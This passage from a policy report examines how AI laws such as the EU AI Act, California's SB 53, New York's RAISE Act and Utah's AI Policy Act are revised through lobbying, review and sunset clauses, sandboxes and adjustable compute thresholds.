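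Lobbying and missing standards partly overlap as explanations. BDI argued that companies would depend on up to 35 standards and need at least a year to adopt even one. The shortage gave companies an argument that governments could accept, and companies made sure governments heard it by lobbying. According to Digital Watch, the Council's text cites delayed standards as one of its reasons. Official reasons show which arguments were considered respectable, but these may not be the arguments that changed anyone's mind.

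A change in economic priorities better explains why the Commission reopened so many laws at once. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* traces the programme to two reports on Europe's economy, by Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution" in November 2024, eight months before the letters asking for a pause. The Commission has since put forward ten omnibus packages, on subjects including farming, chemicals and defence. AI companies cannot have been the main cause of a programme that broad, though they may have influenced its changes to the AI Act. The new reliefs for medium-sized firms fit this explanation, since the Commission proposed similar reliefs in other areas.

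The machinery exemption is harder to explain without lobbying. Missing standards were a reason to allow more time rather than to change the law, and the Commission had not proposed an exemption. On 23 April 2026, Table.Media reported that member states had rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI. Two weeks later they agreed to exempt machinery. Nothing suggests that new evidence about machine safety emerged in that time. Manufacturers had been warning of overregulation for months, according to the organisers of the Hannover trade fair, and the German chancellor and some members of the Parliament supported their requests. Ten governments, including Germany, France and Poland, have also asked the EU to clarify how the AI Act overlaps with machinery law, according to Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules*.

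The exemption could still be an ordinary compromise. The Parliament wanted more concessions to industry than the Council did, and both needed a deal before August. Lobbying probably explains why machinery was under negotiation, and the deadline helps explain why the Council conceded.

The US government also pressed the EU to relax its rules. Vice President JD Vance criticised "excessive" European regulation in February 2025, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl say the Trump administration backed the campaign for a delay. But Washington does not appear to have designed the final law. The general-purpose duties, which fall heavily on American developers, kept their wording, and the AI Office gained more power over the largest platforms, most of which are American. The machinery exemption mainly helps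 manufacturers, many of which are European. American pressure may have mattered more when the Commission decided to reopen its digital laws than in the bargaining over the text.

### Lobbying in California and New York

California requires companies to report how much they spend on lobbying each quarter and which bills they lobbied on, but not how they divided the money among those bills. A company that reports $300,000 and lists 30 bills may have spent nearly all of it on one of them. Companies' public positions are therefore more useful than their lobbying reports for studying SB 53.

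The bill's sponsors included Encode and the Secure AI Project, two groups that campaign for AI safety. Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed it. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had already accepted similar federal or European commitments. OpenAI got much less, since the law lets a state office accept federal standards only for incident reports. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, after legislators had removed the annual audits.

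Anthropic's support probably helped the law by weakening the argument that developers could not operate under it. Anthropic already published a safety framework and would have to change little, so its endorsement is weak evidence that it would have accepted stricter duties, such as a ban on risky releases.

Technology groups campaigned against New York's RAISE Act, and in December 2025 more than 150 parents asked Governor Hochul to sign it unchanged. She signed it that month but required amendments, and safety groups lost a great deal of what was in the bill that legislators had passed. They still gained published safety plans, incident reports and a new regulator, when the alternative may have been no law at all because Hochul had reportedly threatened a veto.

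The record is not enough to determine how much of this came from lobbying. Hochul wanted New York's law to resemble California's, as would a company operating in both states. Her complaint about vague obligations is another possible explanation. Messages between her office and the companies, or successive drafts of the agreement, would be better evidence than the number of meetings.

Campaign money can also influence politicians before anyone votes. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political committees with over $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. That November the group named as its first target Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the Assembly and was running for Congress in Manhattan. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public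 First Action, a rival group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores about a month before Hochul signed the act. The threat could have affected the negotiations, but the primary result could not have, because the vote was in June 2026, six months after the agreement. The committees' wins and losses also don't show how much influence they bought. Committees often back candidates who are already likely to win, and voters may choose those candidates for reasons unrelated to AI.

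In New York, the new regulator will make the next decisions. Research on federal rules suggests that business will have more influence over the regulator than over the legislature, especially if few other groups comment on its rules. Those rules may attract a narrower range of comments than Colorado's, because only a handful of companies must follow them and few outsiders know enough to dispute the technical details.

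## Do scheduled reviews and sunset clauses change laws?

Most revisions so far happened because a government, a company or a campaigner pressed for them. A review clause is meant to tie revision to evidence instead, by requiring an evaluation of the law by a set date. A sunset clause goes further by making the law lapse on a set date unless legislators renew it.

### What a useful review needs

Suppose a law requires firms with at least 100 employees to assess their hiring software every year, and orders a review after three years. The reviewers need data from before the law took effect. They also need a question chosen in advance, such as whether the assessments narrowed the gap between the shares of qualified men and women invited to interview. Otherwise, they can pick whichever measure supports the answer they want.

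Reviewers also need a comparison group. Say the gap fell from 10 percentage points to 6 at the firms the law covers, and from 10 to 8 at slightly smaller firms it does not cover. If the gap would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, the law's effect is (10 − 6) − (10 − 8) = 2 points. Reviewers who looked only at the covered firms would report an effect of 4 points, twice as large.

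A rule can also look harmful because of events it didn't cause. In *Learning from Experience*, Aldy (2014) gives the example of a rule that started in 2009, after which some of the regulated firms closed. The recession might have closed them anyway. Aldy wants agencies to plan how they will compare outcomes with and without the rule when they write it, since it is often too late to collect the data afterwards.

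Someone must also carry out the review, and someone must act on the results. In the United States, reviews have almost always been done by the agency that issued the rule, one rule at a time, according to *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*. That agency knows the rule best but may be reluctant to find fault with it, so Aldy suggests having other officials do the review. Most EU governments publish their evaluations, but few publish a response to them, according to the OECD's *Keeping rules fit for purpose through evaluation and review*.

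### Reviews of American agency rules

President Obama ordered federal agencies in 2011 to plan reviews of their existing rules. Within two years of finalising their plans, the agencies had completed over a third of the more than 650 reviews, and over 90% of the completed reviews led to changes in the rules. The health department expected its changes for hospitals and other health care providers to save more than $5 billion over five years.

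The 90% figure is a poor guide to what a scheduled review will do, because the agencies chose which rules to review and could pick ones they already planned to change. Aldy checked 37 of the listed actions. By September 2014, 25 had led to final rules, but only 14 of those rules mentioned the review programme. Most of these reviews did not measure a rule's actual costs and benefits, and many early ones dealt with reporting requirements.

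Agencies also did little to prepare for later reviews. Aldy examined 134 major rules (typically those that affect the economy by at least $100 million a year) from the 2013 and 2014 reports to Congress. Eight came from the review programme, and none included a plan for a future review. Aldy wrote the assessment for ACUS, a federal body whose 2014 recommendation, *Retrospective Review of Agency Rules*, urged agencies to design new rules so that later reviews would be easier.

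Like the review clauses in AI laws, section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 sets a deadline. Agencies must review a rule within ten years if it has a "significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities", such as small businesses and local governments. *Willful Blindness* (See, 2006) covers every final rule that three departments and the Small Business Administration published in 1993. The agencies had identified 37 of the 309 rules as having such an impact. More than ten years later, they had not announced a section 610 review of any of the 37.

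When agencies did announce reviews, little usually followed. See traced 154 reviews from 1997 to 2005.

| Result of the section 610 review | Reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No final rule | 97 | 63% |
| A rule that appeared to increase burdens on small organisations | 26 | 17% |
| A rule that appeared to reduce them | 15 | 10% |
| Other | 16 | 10% |

See was a lawyer for the oil industry and had earlier overseen compliance with the act at the Small Business Administration, so he had reasons to stress its failures. But the Congressional Research Service's *Reexamining Rules* reached a similar conclusion in 2008. It estimated from agencies' own notices that they were reviewing less than 10% of the rules that affected small organisations.

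The act's wording explains much of this. Congress did not define "significant" or "substantial", so an agency could avoid reviews by deciding that few of its rules qualified. Some agencies argued that the burden came from the statute behind a rule rather than from the rule. Others asked whether amending a rule restarted the ten-year clock. If it did, an agency could put off the review indefinitely by making one small change each decade. Small businesses can sue over a missed review, but a speaker on the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Deep Dive Episode 215* said there have been almost no such lawsuits.

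GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2007) counted over 1,300 reviews by selected agencies from 2001 to 2006. Of these, the Congressional Research Service notes, voluntary reviews led to rule changes more often than mandatory ones. This does not show that requiring reviews makes them worse, because agencies probably volunteer for a review when they already see a problem. A review can also be useful without changing a rule, if it finds that the rule is good.

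### Evaluations by the European Commission

There is better European evidence on whether reviews happen than on whether they change laws. *Closing the regulatory cycle* (Mastenbroek, van Voorst and Meuwese, 2016) examined the European Commission's evaluations of EU laws and found that the Commission mostly evaluated a law when the law required it. A review clause therefore seems to make an evaluation more likely.

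By the end of 2012, the Commission had evaluated only 33% of the major laws from 2000 to 2002, according to *Ex-post evaluation by the European Commission* (van Voorst, 2015), a summary by one of the study's researchers. The study also assessed the quality of 216 evaluations. Of these, 52% examined a law's effects on society, while the rest covered only matters such as whether governments had put it into national law and enforced it. Only 29% gave enough information for someone else to repeat the evaluation, and 15% justified their choice of methods.

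Van Voorst also describes a related study of 220 evaluations, which found that the European Parliament had used only 34 of them to hold the Commission to account. The Parliament used evaluations more often when the law was controversial among its members. The figure does not show how often evaluations led to amendments, because the Commission can act on an evaluation without pressure from the Parliament.

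These studies are old, and the Commission issued new evaluation guidelines in 2015. The think tank Bruegel still finds the quality of evaluations "wanting".

### The AI Act's review timetable

Article 112 of the AI Act orders several reviews on different dates.

| Deadline | What the Commission must assess |
|---|---|
| Every year | Whether to change the list of prohibited practices or the list of sensitive uses |
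| 2 August 2028 | Transparency duties, supervision, the AI Office's powers and the broad headings in the list of sensitive uses |
| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The whole act |
| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement |

The AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties but did not change Article 112, so the reviewers will have less experience to work with.

| Review | High-risk duties | Months in application, original dates | Months in application, current dates |
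|---|---|---|---|
| August 2028 | Sensitive uses | 24 | 8 |
| August 2028 | Products | 12 | 0 |
| August 2029 | Sensitive uses | 36 | 20 |
| August 2029 | Products | 24 | 12 |

In practice the Commission will have even less, because it needs time to collect and analyse the data. Few systems may be subject to the duties by then, because those already on sale are exempt. The exempt systems could be a useful comparison group, but only if somebody collects data on them, and their providers do not have to produce the same records.

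Article 112 also requires the Commission to pay particular attention to authorities' resources, penalties, technical standards and the number of companies entering the market. These are easy to count, but they do not show whether high-risk systems treat people better than before. A review based mainly on them would resemble the half of the older EU evaluations that did not cover effects on society. The Commission's duty to act is also weak, since it need only propose amendments "where appropriate".

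The yearly assessments should be the fastest way to update the European Union's AI Act. In the summer of 2025, the Commission asked the public whether to change the act's list of prohibited practices or its list of high-risk uses. A year later, lawmakers added two bans to the first list. The preamble to the amending law mentions that this list is to be kept under review but cites no findings from a yearly assessment.

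The Commission also started a "digital fitness check" of the EU's digital laws. As the OECD's *European Union* explains, a fitness check considers the combined effect of several measures in a policy area, whereas an ordinary evaluation covers one law. It is therefore a suitable way to examine AI companies' complaint that the AI Act, the GDPR and product laws overlap. But the Commission opened the public consultation on 19 November 2025, the day it proposed the AI Omnibus, so the answers could not have shaped the proposal. The consultation closed on 11 March 2026, and the Parliament adopted its first amendments to the proposal 15 days later.

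### Learning from experience or revising a forecast

When the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, the act's first prohibitions and the AI literacy duty had applied for 290 days, and the duties for general-purpose models for 109. The high-risk duties did not yet apply. The amending law's preamble says that experience with the parts that already apply can inform the rest, and cites delays with standards and national authorities.

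That evidence is about preparing for the duties, so it cannot show whether they reduce harm or what they cost once firms have the standards. Other early revisions were based on different kinds of evidence.

| Change | Had anyone performed the duty? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Looser US guidelines on recombinant DNA | Yes, for over two years | Experiments without harm, and a scientific workshop |
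| Softer AI literacy duty in the EU | Yes, for nine months before the proposal | Firms' reports of the burden |
| Later start for high-risk duties in the EU | No | Missing standards and authorities |
| End of Colorado's impact assessments | No | Predicted costs |

Cost forecasts can be too high or too low. Aldy describes a study by Winston Harrington and colleagues that compared forecasts with later results for about twenty regulations. Agencies tended to overestimate both total costs and total benefits because they assumed that everyone would comply, but their estimates per unit were about right. If an agency expects 1,000 firms to spend $50,000 each, it forecasts a cost of $50 million. If only 700 comply, the cost is $35 million, though the estimate per firm was correct. The benefits may shrink in the same proportion.

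Larger samples produced conflicting results. The president's budget office reviewed 47 rules in 2005 and concluded that agencies tended to overstate benefits relative to costs. Harrington re-examined the evidence and found that agencies more often understated benefits relative to costs. Large companies reported first-year costs under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that were far higher than the official forecast. Reviewers have no standard correction to apply to a forecast in place of real data.

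A review before a duty applies is also likely to favour cuts. A company can estimate the cost of an impact assessment before doing one, but it cannot know how much discrimination the assessment will uncover, so the benefits mostly go unquantified. Morgenstern's *Retrospective analysis of US federal environmental regulation* finds a similar bias in many agency reviews of rules already in use, which typically focus on paperwork and on the rules that attract the most complaints. Measuring a rule's actual effects takes more work.

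### When a law expires by default

A sunset clause fixes the main weakness of a review clause, because legislators who ignore the deadline lose the law. It also requires the law's supporters, rather than its opponents, to win a majority. Suppose two legislative chambers and a governor must all agree to any change, and each has a 70% chance of supporting a duty. If they decide independently and the law has no sunset clause, the chance that all three oppose the duty and repeal it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%. If the law expires unless renewed, all three must support it, and the chance of that is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The sunset clause therefore lowers the duty's chance of survival from 97% to 34% with the same level of support.

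In practice, politicians bargain, so the difference is usually smaller, and in American states it has often been very small. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and 36 states had one within about five years. Most of these laws apply to agencies and licensing boards, which must justify their existence every few years. Richard Kearney's 1990 survey in *Public Administration Review* found that about a dozen states had since repealed or suspended their sunset laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and abolished few important agencies.

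Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons, writing in the *Monthly Labor Review* in 2015, found only eight cases in 40 years of a state ending the licensing of an occupation, although sunset reviews had repeatedly recommended it. Licensed workers lobby for renewal because the rules keep competitors out. This fits Patashnik's theory that laws survive when people have a stake in them. It gives less reason to expect AI laws to survive, because the firms that must write impact assessments would rather see the duty expire.

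The 1994 US assault weapons ban prohibited the sale of many semi-automatic rifles and large ammunition magazines for ten years but exempted those already made. Christopher Koper, who evaluated the ban for the Justice Department in 2004, thought it was too early to judge its effect on gun crime, largely because so many exempt magazines were still in circulation. The ban expired that September, so its organised opponents never had to win a vote for repeal. An AI duty with a sunset clause and a generous exemption for existing systems could also expire before anyone knew whether it worked.

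A stronger argument for sunsets is that they can help a law pass. A legislator who doubts that a rule will work may accept it for three years but not permanently. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that temporary laws can be sensible when a problem is new and information will improve. Another legal scholar, Rebecca Kysar, had warned in a 2006 article on tax law that each renewal also gives legislators a chance to collect support from the interest groups affected. If an AI duty had a sunset clause, those groups would have to organise again at every renewal, which is easier for a large company than for job applicants.

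### Utah's temporary AI law

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, signed in March 2024, took effect on 1 May that year and had a sunset clause, so it was due to expire a year later. The act required businesses to tell customers who asked that they were dealing with generative AI, and required people in licensed occupations to tell clients without being asked. It also set up a state office to study AI policy.

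In March 2025 the legislature extended the act to July 2027 and narrowed it. A customer now has to ask clearly before a business must disclose that it is using AI. Licensed workers have to disclose it unprompted only in "high-risk" interactions, a category based on sensitive data and advice on matters such as health, law and money. A business is also protected from penalties if its AI system clearly identifies itself as AI throughout the conversation. A licensed hairdresser whose chatbot advises clients on hair colour would probably have needed a notice under the original act but not under the amended one, unless a client asked.

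The case partly supports both sides of the argument. The expiry date forced a decision within a year, and legislators could draw on almost a year of experience with the law, which Colorado's legislators never had. The state office had chosen mental health as its first subject, and in 2025 the legislature also passed a separate law on mental health chatbots that restricts advertising and the sale of users' data.

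But Utah's renewal also gave opponents of the original notices a second chance, and it narrowed the duty. A year is enough to learn that a notice annoys customers or that businesses find the wording unclear, but hardly enough to learn whether notices stop people from being misled. Colorado's legislature removed far more of its 2024 act, which had no sunset clause, so an expiry date is not the main factor in how much of a law survives. Under the 2025 extension, Utah's regular session starting in January 2027 would be the last before the act lapses.

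Legislators can also put the expiry date on an exemption instead of a duty, so that the law becomes stricter if they do nothing. Colorado did this with firms' right to correct violations, and California did it with its exemption for employee data. Companies that want to keep the exemption must then get an extension passed, which the people the duty protects need only block.

The AI Act uses a milder form of sunset clause for the Commission's powers to change technical details. Most of these powers last until August 2029, and the AI Omnibus added two that last five years from July 2026. The powers renew automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before they end. The Commission must report on them nine months before the end, so lawmakers have a fixed date to reconsider the powers but don't have to pass a new law to keep them.

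## Does adaptive regulation work?

The Commission's powers to update parts of the AI Act are a form of adaptive regulation, in which lawmakers set a procedure in advance for changing a rule as evidence arrives. Such regulation works if officials change the rule in response to that evidence, soon enough to matter, and without leaving people less protected.

Suppose a regulator requires developers to test, with 200 fixed questions, whether a chatbot would help someone make a pathogen. After a year the questions leak, and new chatbots pass because the answers were in their training data. The rule has adapted successfully if the regulator notices and, before the next models come out, writes new questions that are at least as hard. Colorado's 2024 act has changed often, but that alone does not make it adaptive.

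### Five programmes out of 32

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American programmes with both a commitment to re-examine a rule and a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that purpose. They collected 32 federal initiatives, mostly on health, safety and the environment. They excluded more than half because the changes were minor or because nobody could confirm that the agency had carried out its plan. Six of the excluded initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years.

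Some other agencies changed rules without studying what the rules had achieved. The highway safety agency published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case where it had used one to adjust a rule.

Five programmes remained, covering air quality, aircraft safety, medicines, human nutrition and animal nutrition. The search was informal, so five out of 32 is not a reliable success rate. Congress or another outside body had usually imposed the arrangement, because agencies worried about looking indecisive and had little money to re-examine old rules.

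In aircraft safety, accidents prompt reviews. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, while a separate agency licenses aircraft. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors on some DC-10 aircraft failed in flight. The board has issued well over 10,000 recommendations on all kinds of transport, and the responsible authorities have adopted more than 80% of them.

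The board also studies near misses. Incident reports could give AI regulators similar evidence, but New York's amended law generally doesn't require developers to report the theft of a model's weights until somebody is hurt. Neither New York nor California has set up a separate body to investigate AI incidents.

### How the air-quality reviews work

In 1977 Congress ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to re-examine its limits on common air pollutants every five years. The agency's research staff first summarise the science on a pollutant's health effects, and a committee of outside scientists checks the summary. Policy officials consider whether to recommend a new limit only after this check, and the head of the agency decides. The Supreme Court has ruled that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets these limits, so an industry cannot get a looser limit just by showing that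 compliance is expensive.

The reviews changed what the EPA regulates as well as how strictly. Its first limits on particles covered smoke and dust of all sizes. Studies then linked the worst health effects to smaller particles, and the agency set limits for those under 10 micrometres across and later for those under 2.5. Congress had provided more money for this research than the EPA requested, and independent scientists helped direct it towards gaps that mattered for the next review. A scheduled review gives researchers and funders a date by which their results could change a rule, whereas they have little reason to study one that everyone considers permanent.

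McCray and colleagues found that the EPA often missed its five-year deadlines and began several reviews only after opponents sued. It had still completed reviews for six pollutants, tightening some limits and relaxing others. The researchers cite estimates that the Clean Air Act accounts for about three-quarters of the benefits of all federal regulation, and that controlling particles accounts for 90% of the Act's benefits, and so for about two-thirds of the total.

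Politics has strained the system since then. The EPA cut its annual limit for fine particles from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 12 in 2012. In 2018 it dismissed a panel of outside particle specialists, and in 2020 it kept the limit at 12. A new administration cut the limit to 9 in 2024, and in November 2025 the next one asked a court to strike down that cut. The programme has used evidence well and increased protection over several decades, but it has rarely been on time.

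### How often to review a rule

Planned adaptation is one of several methods in a framework by Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener of Duke University. Harvard Kennedy School's *Adaptive Regulation* (2019), a summary of a talk by Wiener, also lists responding to crises, running experiments, and learning from places with different rules. Another method is adaptive licensing, in which a regulator first approves a product for limited use and widens the approval as evidence comes in. The system's designers must also choose how often to review a rule, who decides, and whether changes happen automatically.

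The right way to review a rule depends on the purpose of the review. *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis* distinguishes between checking whether a rule is still relevant, improving it, and learning lessons for regulation in general. The agency in charge of an AI hiring rule might be well placed to improve the rule, but someone who can compare many agencies is more likely to notice that they all overestimate costs.

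In *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (2021), Bennear and Wiener identify at least 20 federal statutes that require reviews at fixed intervals, and at least 20 more that require them "periodically" or "from time to time". Their interviews suggested that agencies are more likely to carry out a review when the statute specifies the interval. But the statutes typically give no reason for choosing, say, five years over ten. Bennear and Wiener argue that reviews should be more frequent when circumstances change quickly and less frequent when reviewing is costly.

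A simple model shows the trade-off in how often to review a rule. Suppose each review costs $8 million, and the yearly loss from an outdated rule starts at zero after a review and grows by $1 million a year. With a review every T years, the average yearly cost in millions of dollars is 8/T + T/2. The lowest average is $4 million, with a review every four years. Reviews every two years or every eight would each cost $5 million a year. If the loss grew four times as fast, the best interval would fall to two years.

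AI changes quickly, which favours short intervals between reviews, but regulators can sustain them only if each review takes few resources. According to Bennear and Wiener, the agencies with the best reviews collect data continuously instead of rushing to write a report before the deadline.

Rowell and Wiener (2026), in *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, recommend adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies. They make an exception for extreme risks and suggest planning for scenarios before such risks appear. This exception matters for frontier models because a regulator can correct a rule on hiring software after seeing the software's mistakes, but cannot rely on that method if a model's first serious mistake could help start a pandemic.

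### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets companies test new products for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, often with extra guidance or relief from some rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority pioneered the idea in 2015 for financial technology, and more than 50 countries have since adopted it.

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) examines how entering the British sandbox affected firms. Firms entered at different times, so the researchers could compare changes after entry with those at similar firms outside the sandbox. Entry increased the capital a firm raised by 15% and its probability of raising any by 50%. It also made firms more likely to survive and led to more patents.

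An earlier version, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), used data from 2014 to 2019 and found that small and young firms gained the most. Firms gained less if their chief executive had a background in financial law, which suggests that the regulator's guidance was part of the benefit. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) also found signs that the sandbox had positive effects beyond the participating firms.

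None of these outcomes measures safety. A lender could leave the sandbox, raise 15% more capital and use it to sell unsuitable loans to more people, yet still survive for years and earn its investors a profit. A study of safety would compare customers' losses, complaints or error rates inside and outside the sandbox. To show that the sandbox made regulation more adaptive, the study would also have to identify rules that the regulator changed because of what it learned there.

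*The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) lists sandboxes among the AI Act's instruments for regulatory learning. A company testing a system in a sandbox cannot be fined for breaching the act if it follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, though it remains liable for harm to others. In return, the authority can examine the system before it goes on sale. National authorities must report on their sandboxes to the AI Office every year, so lessons from one country can reach the others.

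Each country had to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus moved the deadline to 2 August 2027, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL (2026) notes. The new deadline is four months before the high-risk duties start for sensitive uses, so a six-month test that began on that date would end after the duties had started. Spain moved earlier, choosing 12 projects for its sandbox in April 2025. Its AI agency drew on the pilot for 16 guides it published that December. This is some evidence that sandboxes can improve guidance, though Spain could not change the act itself.

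### AI rules that officials can adjust

| Adjustable part | Who can change it | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| EU threshold for the most powerful models, 10^25 operations | Commission | Same figure after the AI Omnibus |
| EU list of sensitive uses | Commission | Public consultation in 2025; no confirmed change |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | AI Office, with developers and others | In use since August 2025 |
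| California's definitions of frontier models and developers | Legislature, after yearly advice | First advice due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York's detailed reporting rules | Department of Financial Services | Duties under the act start on 1 January 2027 |

The AI Act requires the Commission to change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act when necessary, for example because algorithms or chips have improved. The Commission can also put a model that falls below the threshold in the most powerful group, based on factors such as its abilities and number of users. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to such a model.

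The Commission can add a sensitive use if it is at least as risky as those already listed, but only within the act's eight existing areas. It could probably add AI tutors for schoolchildren, because education is one of those areas, but not companion chatbots as a group, because none of the areas covers them. To remove a use, the Commission must find that it no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not reduce the overall level of protection. These conditions make it harder for officials to use updates to weaken the act.

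These criteria contain no numbers. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) points out that it is unclear what information would lead the EU to add or remove a use. Companies therefore cannot predict changes with much confidence, and campaigners cannot easily show that a change is overdue.

Delegated acts also cannot change the law's basic design. The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems mainly by their use. The Council and the Parliament then added a chapter on general-purpose models while the law was still a bill, according to the European Parliament's timeline. If those models had become popular after the law was adopted, adding the chapter would have required an amending law.

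The code of practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties on documentation, copyright and severe risks. Independent experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version in July 2025, over two months late. The first two drafts treated large-scale discrimination as one of the main risks to assess. The third moved it to a list of additional risks to consider, despite objections from civil society groups. Under the final code, outside evaluators should test the most powerful models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or its developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one.

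Most of the leading Western developers signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses must still comply with the act and show its compliance in another way. The European Parliament notes that the Commission had not requested technical standards for these models by October 2026 and was pointing developers to the code instead. Unlike a harmonised standard, the code does not create a legal presumption that a developer complies with the act.

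The changes between drafts came more from negotiation than from experience, because no developer had yet used the code. The Commission expects to review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. Reviewers will have little enforcement evidence because, according to FEDIL, the AI Office gained its full powers over these models only in August 2026.

In California, SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider scientific developments and thresholds used elsewhere. It should prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer know before training whether the law will apply. These criteria favour a measure like computation over tests of dangerous abilities, which a developer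 can run only once it has a model. The department can only advise, so the legislature would have to pass a bill to change a definition.

New York's Department of Financial Services has the rulemaking power that California's agency lacks. But an agency normally cannot rewrite a definition in a statute, so changing New York's threshold of 10^26 operations would probably also require a new law.

### What happens to a fixed threshold

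Suppose that at the start of 2026, training a model to give expert help with a biological weapon takes 10^26 operations, and that better methods divide that number by three each year. After t years, a developer needs 10^26 / 3^t operations.

| Start of year | Operations needed for the same ability | Above New York's and California's threshold? | Above the EU's threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.0 × 10^26 | Right at the threshold | Yes |
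| 2027 | 3.3 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2028 | 1.1 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2029 | 3.7 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 2030 | 1.2 × 10^24 | No | No |

Even if computing prices stayed the same, a training run that cost $100 million in 2026 would cost about $1.2 million in 2030. Meanwhile, the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations could grow because large companies keep training bigger ones. The law would seem to reach further, even though the ability it was meant to control had spread to models it did not cover.

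The problem is smaller under the New York and California definitions because, as Cooley notes, they count later training, such as fine-tuning. A model can therefore cross the threshold after its initial training.

Whether officials should lower the threshold depends on its purpose. To keep covering models with the same dangerous ability, they would have to cut it by two-thirds each year, reaching 1.2 × 10^24 by 2030. To cover only the largest models, they would have to raise it. If the largest training runs grew fourfold each year, the threshold would reach 2.6 × 10^28 by 2030, about 20,000 times higher. The AI Act is not clear about which purpose the threshold serves. It mentions better algorithms, which are a reason to lower the threshold, but also says that the threshold should reflect "the state of the art", which could be a reason to raise it.

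The speed of an update matters too. If California's department recommends a lower threshold on 1 January 2027 and the legislature agrees that year, an ordinary bill would take effect in January 2028. By then, the computation needed in this example would have fallen to a ninth of its level at the start of 2026. Once the Commission adopts a delegated act, the Parliament and the Council have three to six months to object, during which the computation needed would fall by 24% to 42%.

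Even if the threshold fell every year, a start-up that spent $1.2 million training the model in 2030 would not have to publish a safety plan unless it also met the revenue test in New York and California.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) offers theoretical support for adjustable limits. It models a regulator that does not know what extra information companies have. The best policy in the model combines a fixed tax with a cap that tightens or loosens as the regulator's beliefs change. In practice, lobbying and legislative delay can keep the cap from matching those beliefs.

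### Uncertainty, accountability and capture

Companies may prefer a stable but poor rule to a better one that keeps changing. If a developer spends $1 million on a testing system and the required test changes a year later, much of that money is wasted. This is a reasonable objection to frequent or unannounced changes, but a fixed statute does not guarantee stability either. Providers of high-risk systems could not be certain until July 2026 that their August deadline had moved. Scheduled reviews, with a minimum notice period before any change applies, could make planning easier.

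The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025), an essay by the legal scholar Thibault Schrepel, proposes clear triggers for revision, such as a set number of reported incidents or a set level of compliance costs for small companies. Companies would know what could trigger a revision, but they would also supply most of the numbers. A company would have a reason to classify its own incident as minor if 50 serious incidents triggered stricter duties, and to report high costs if high costs triggered lighter ones.

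*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* identifies advantages in more open-ended standards, which let regulators respond to information that nobody foresaw. These standards can be combined with fixed numerical thresholds by letting a threshold trigger a public review without deciding its result. Companies would then gain less from manipulating the figures, and regulators could still open a review for other reasons.

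Another objection is that adjustable rules move important choices from elected legislators to officials. In the EU, the Parliament can block a delegated act only with a majority of all its members, not just of those who vote, so absences favor the Commission. Strict conditions in the original law, like those on removing a sensitive use, are probably a better safeguard because they apply even when few politicians are paying attention.

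Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises, is harder to avoid. Companies can afford to take part in every update, and research suggests that business has more influence in federal agencies than in legislatures. McCray and colleagues speculate that public-interest groups avoid reopening old rules partly because they expect to be outspent. During the drafting of the EU's code of practice, model developers had their own workshops with the experts, which Corporate Europe Observatory criticised as privileged access.

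All five American programmes reduced this risk by separating the people who assess the evidence from those who change the rule. The EPA's dismissal of its specialists in 2018 suggests that legislators should protect that separation in the statute. In New York, the same office will receive developers' reports, assess them and write the rules, so an independent scientific panel with the right to see the reports and publish its advice would be useful.
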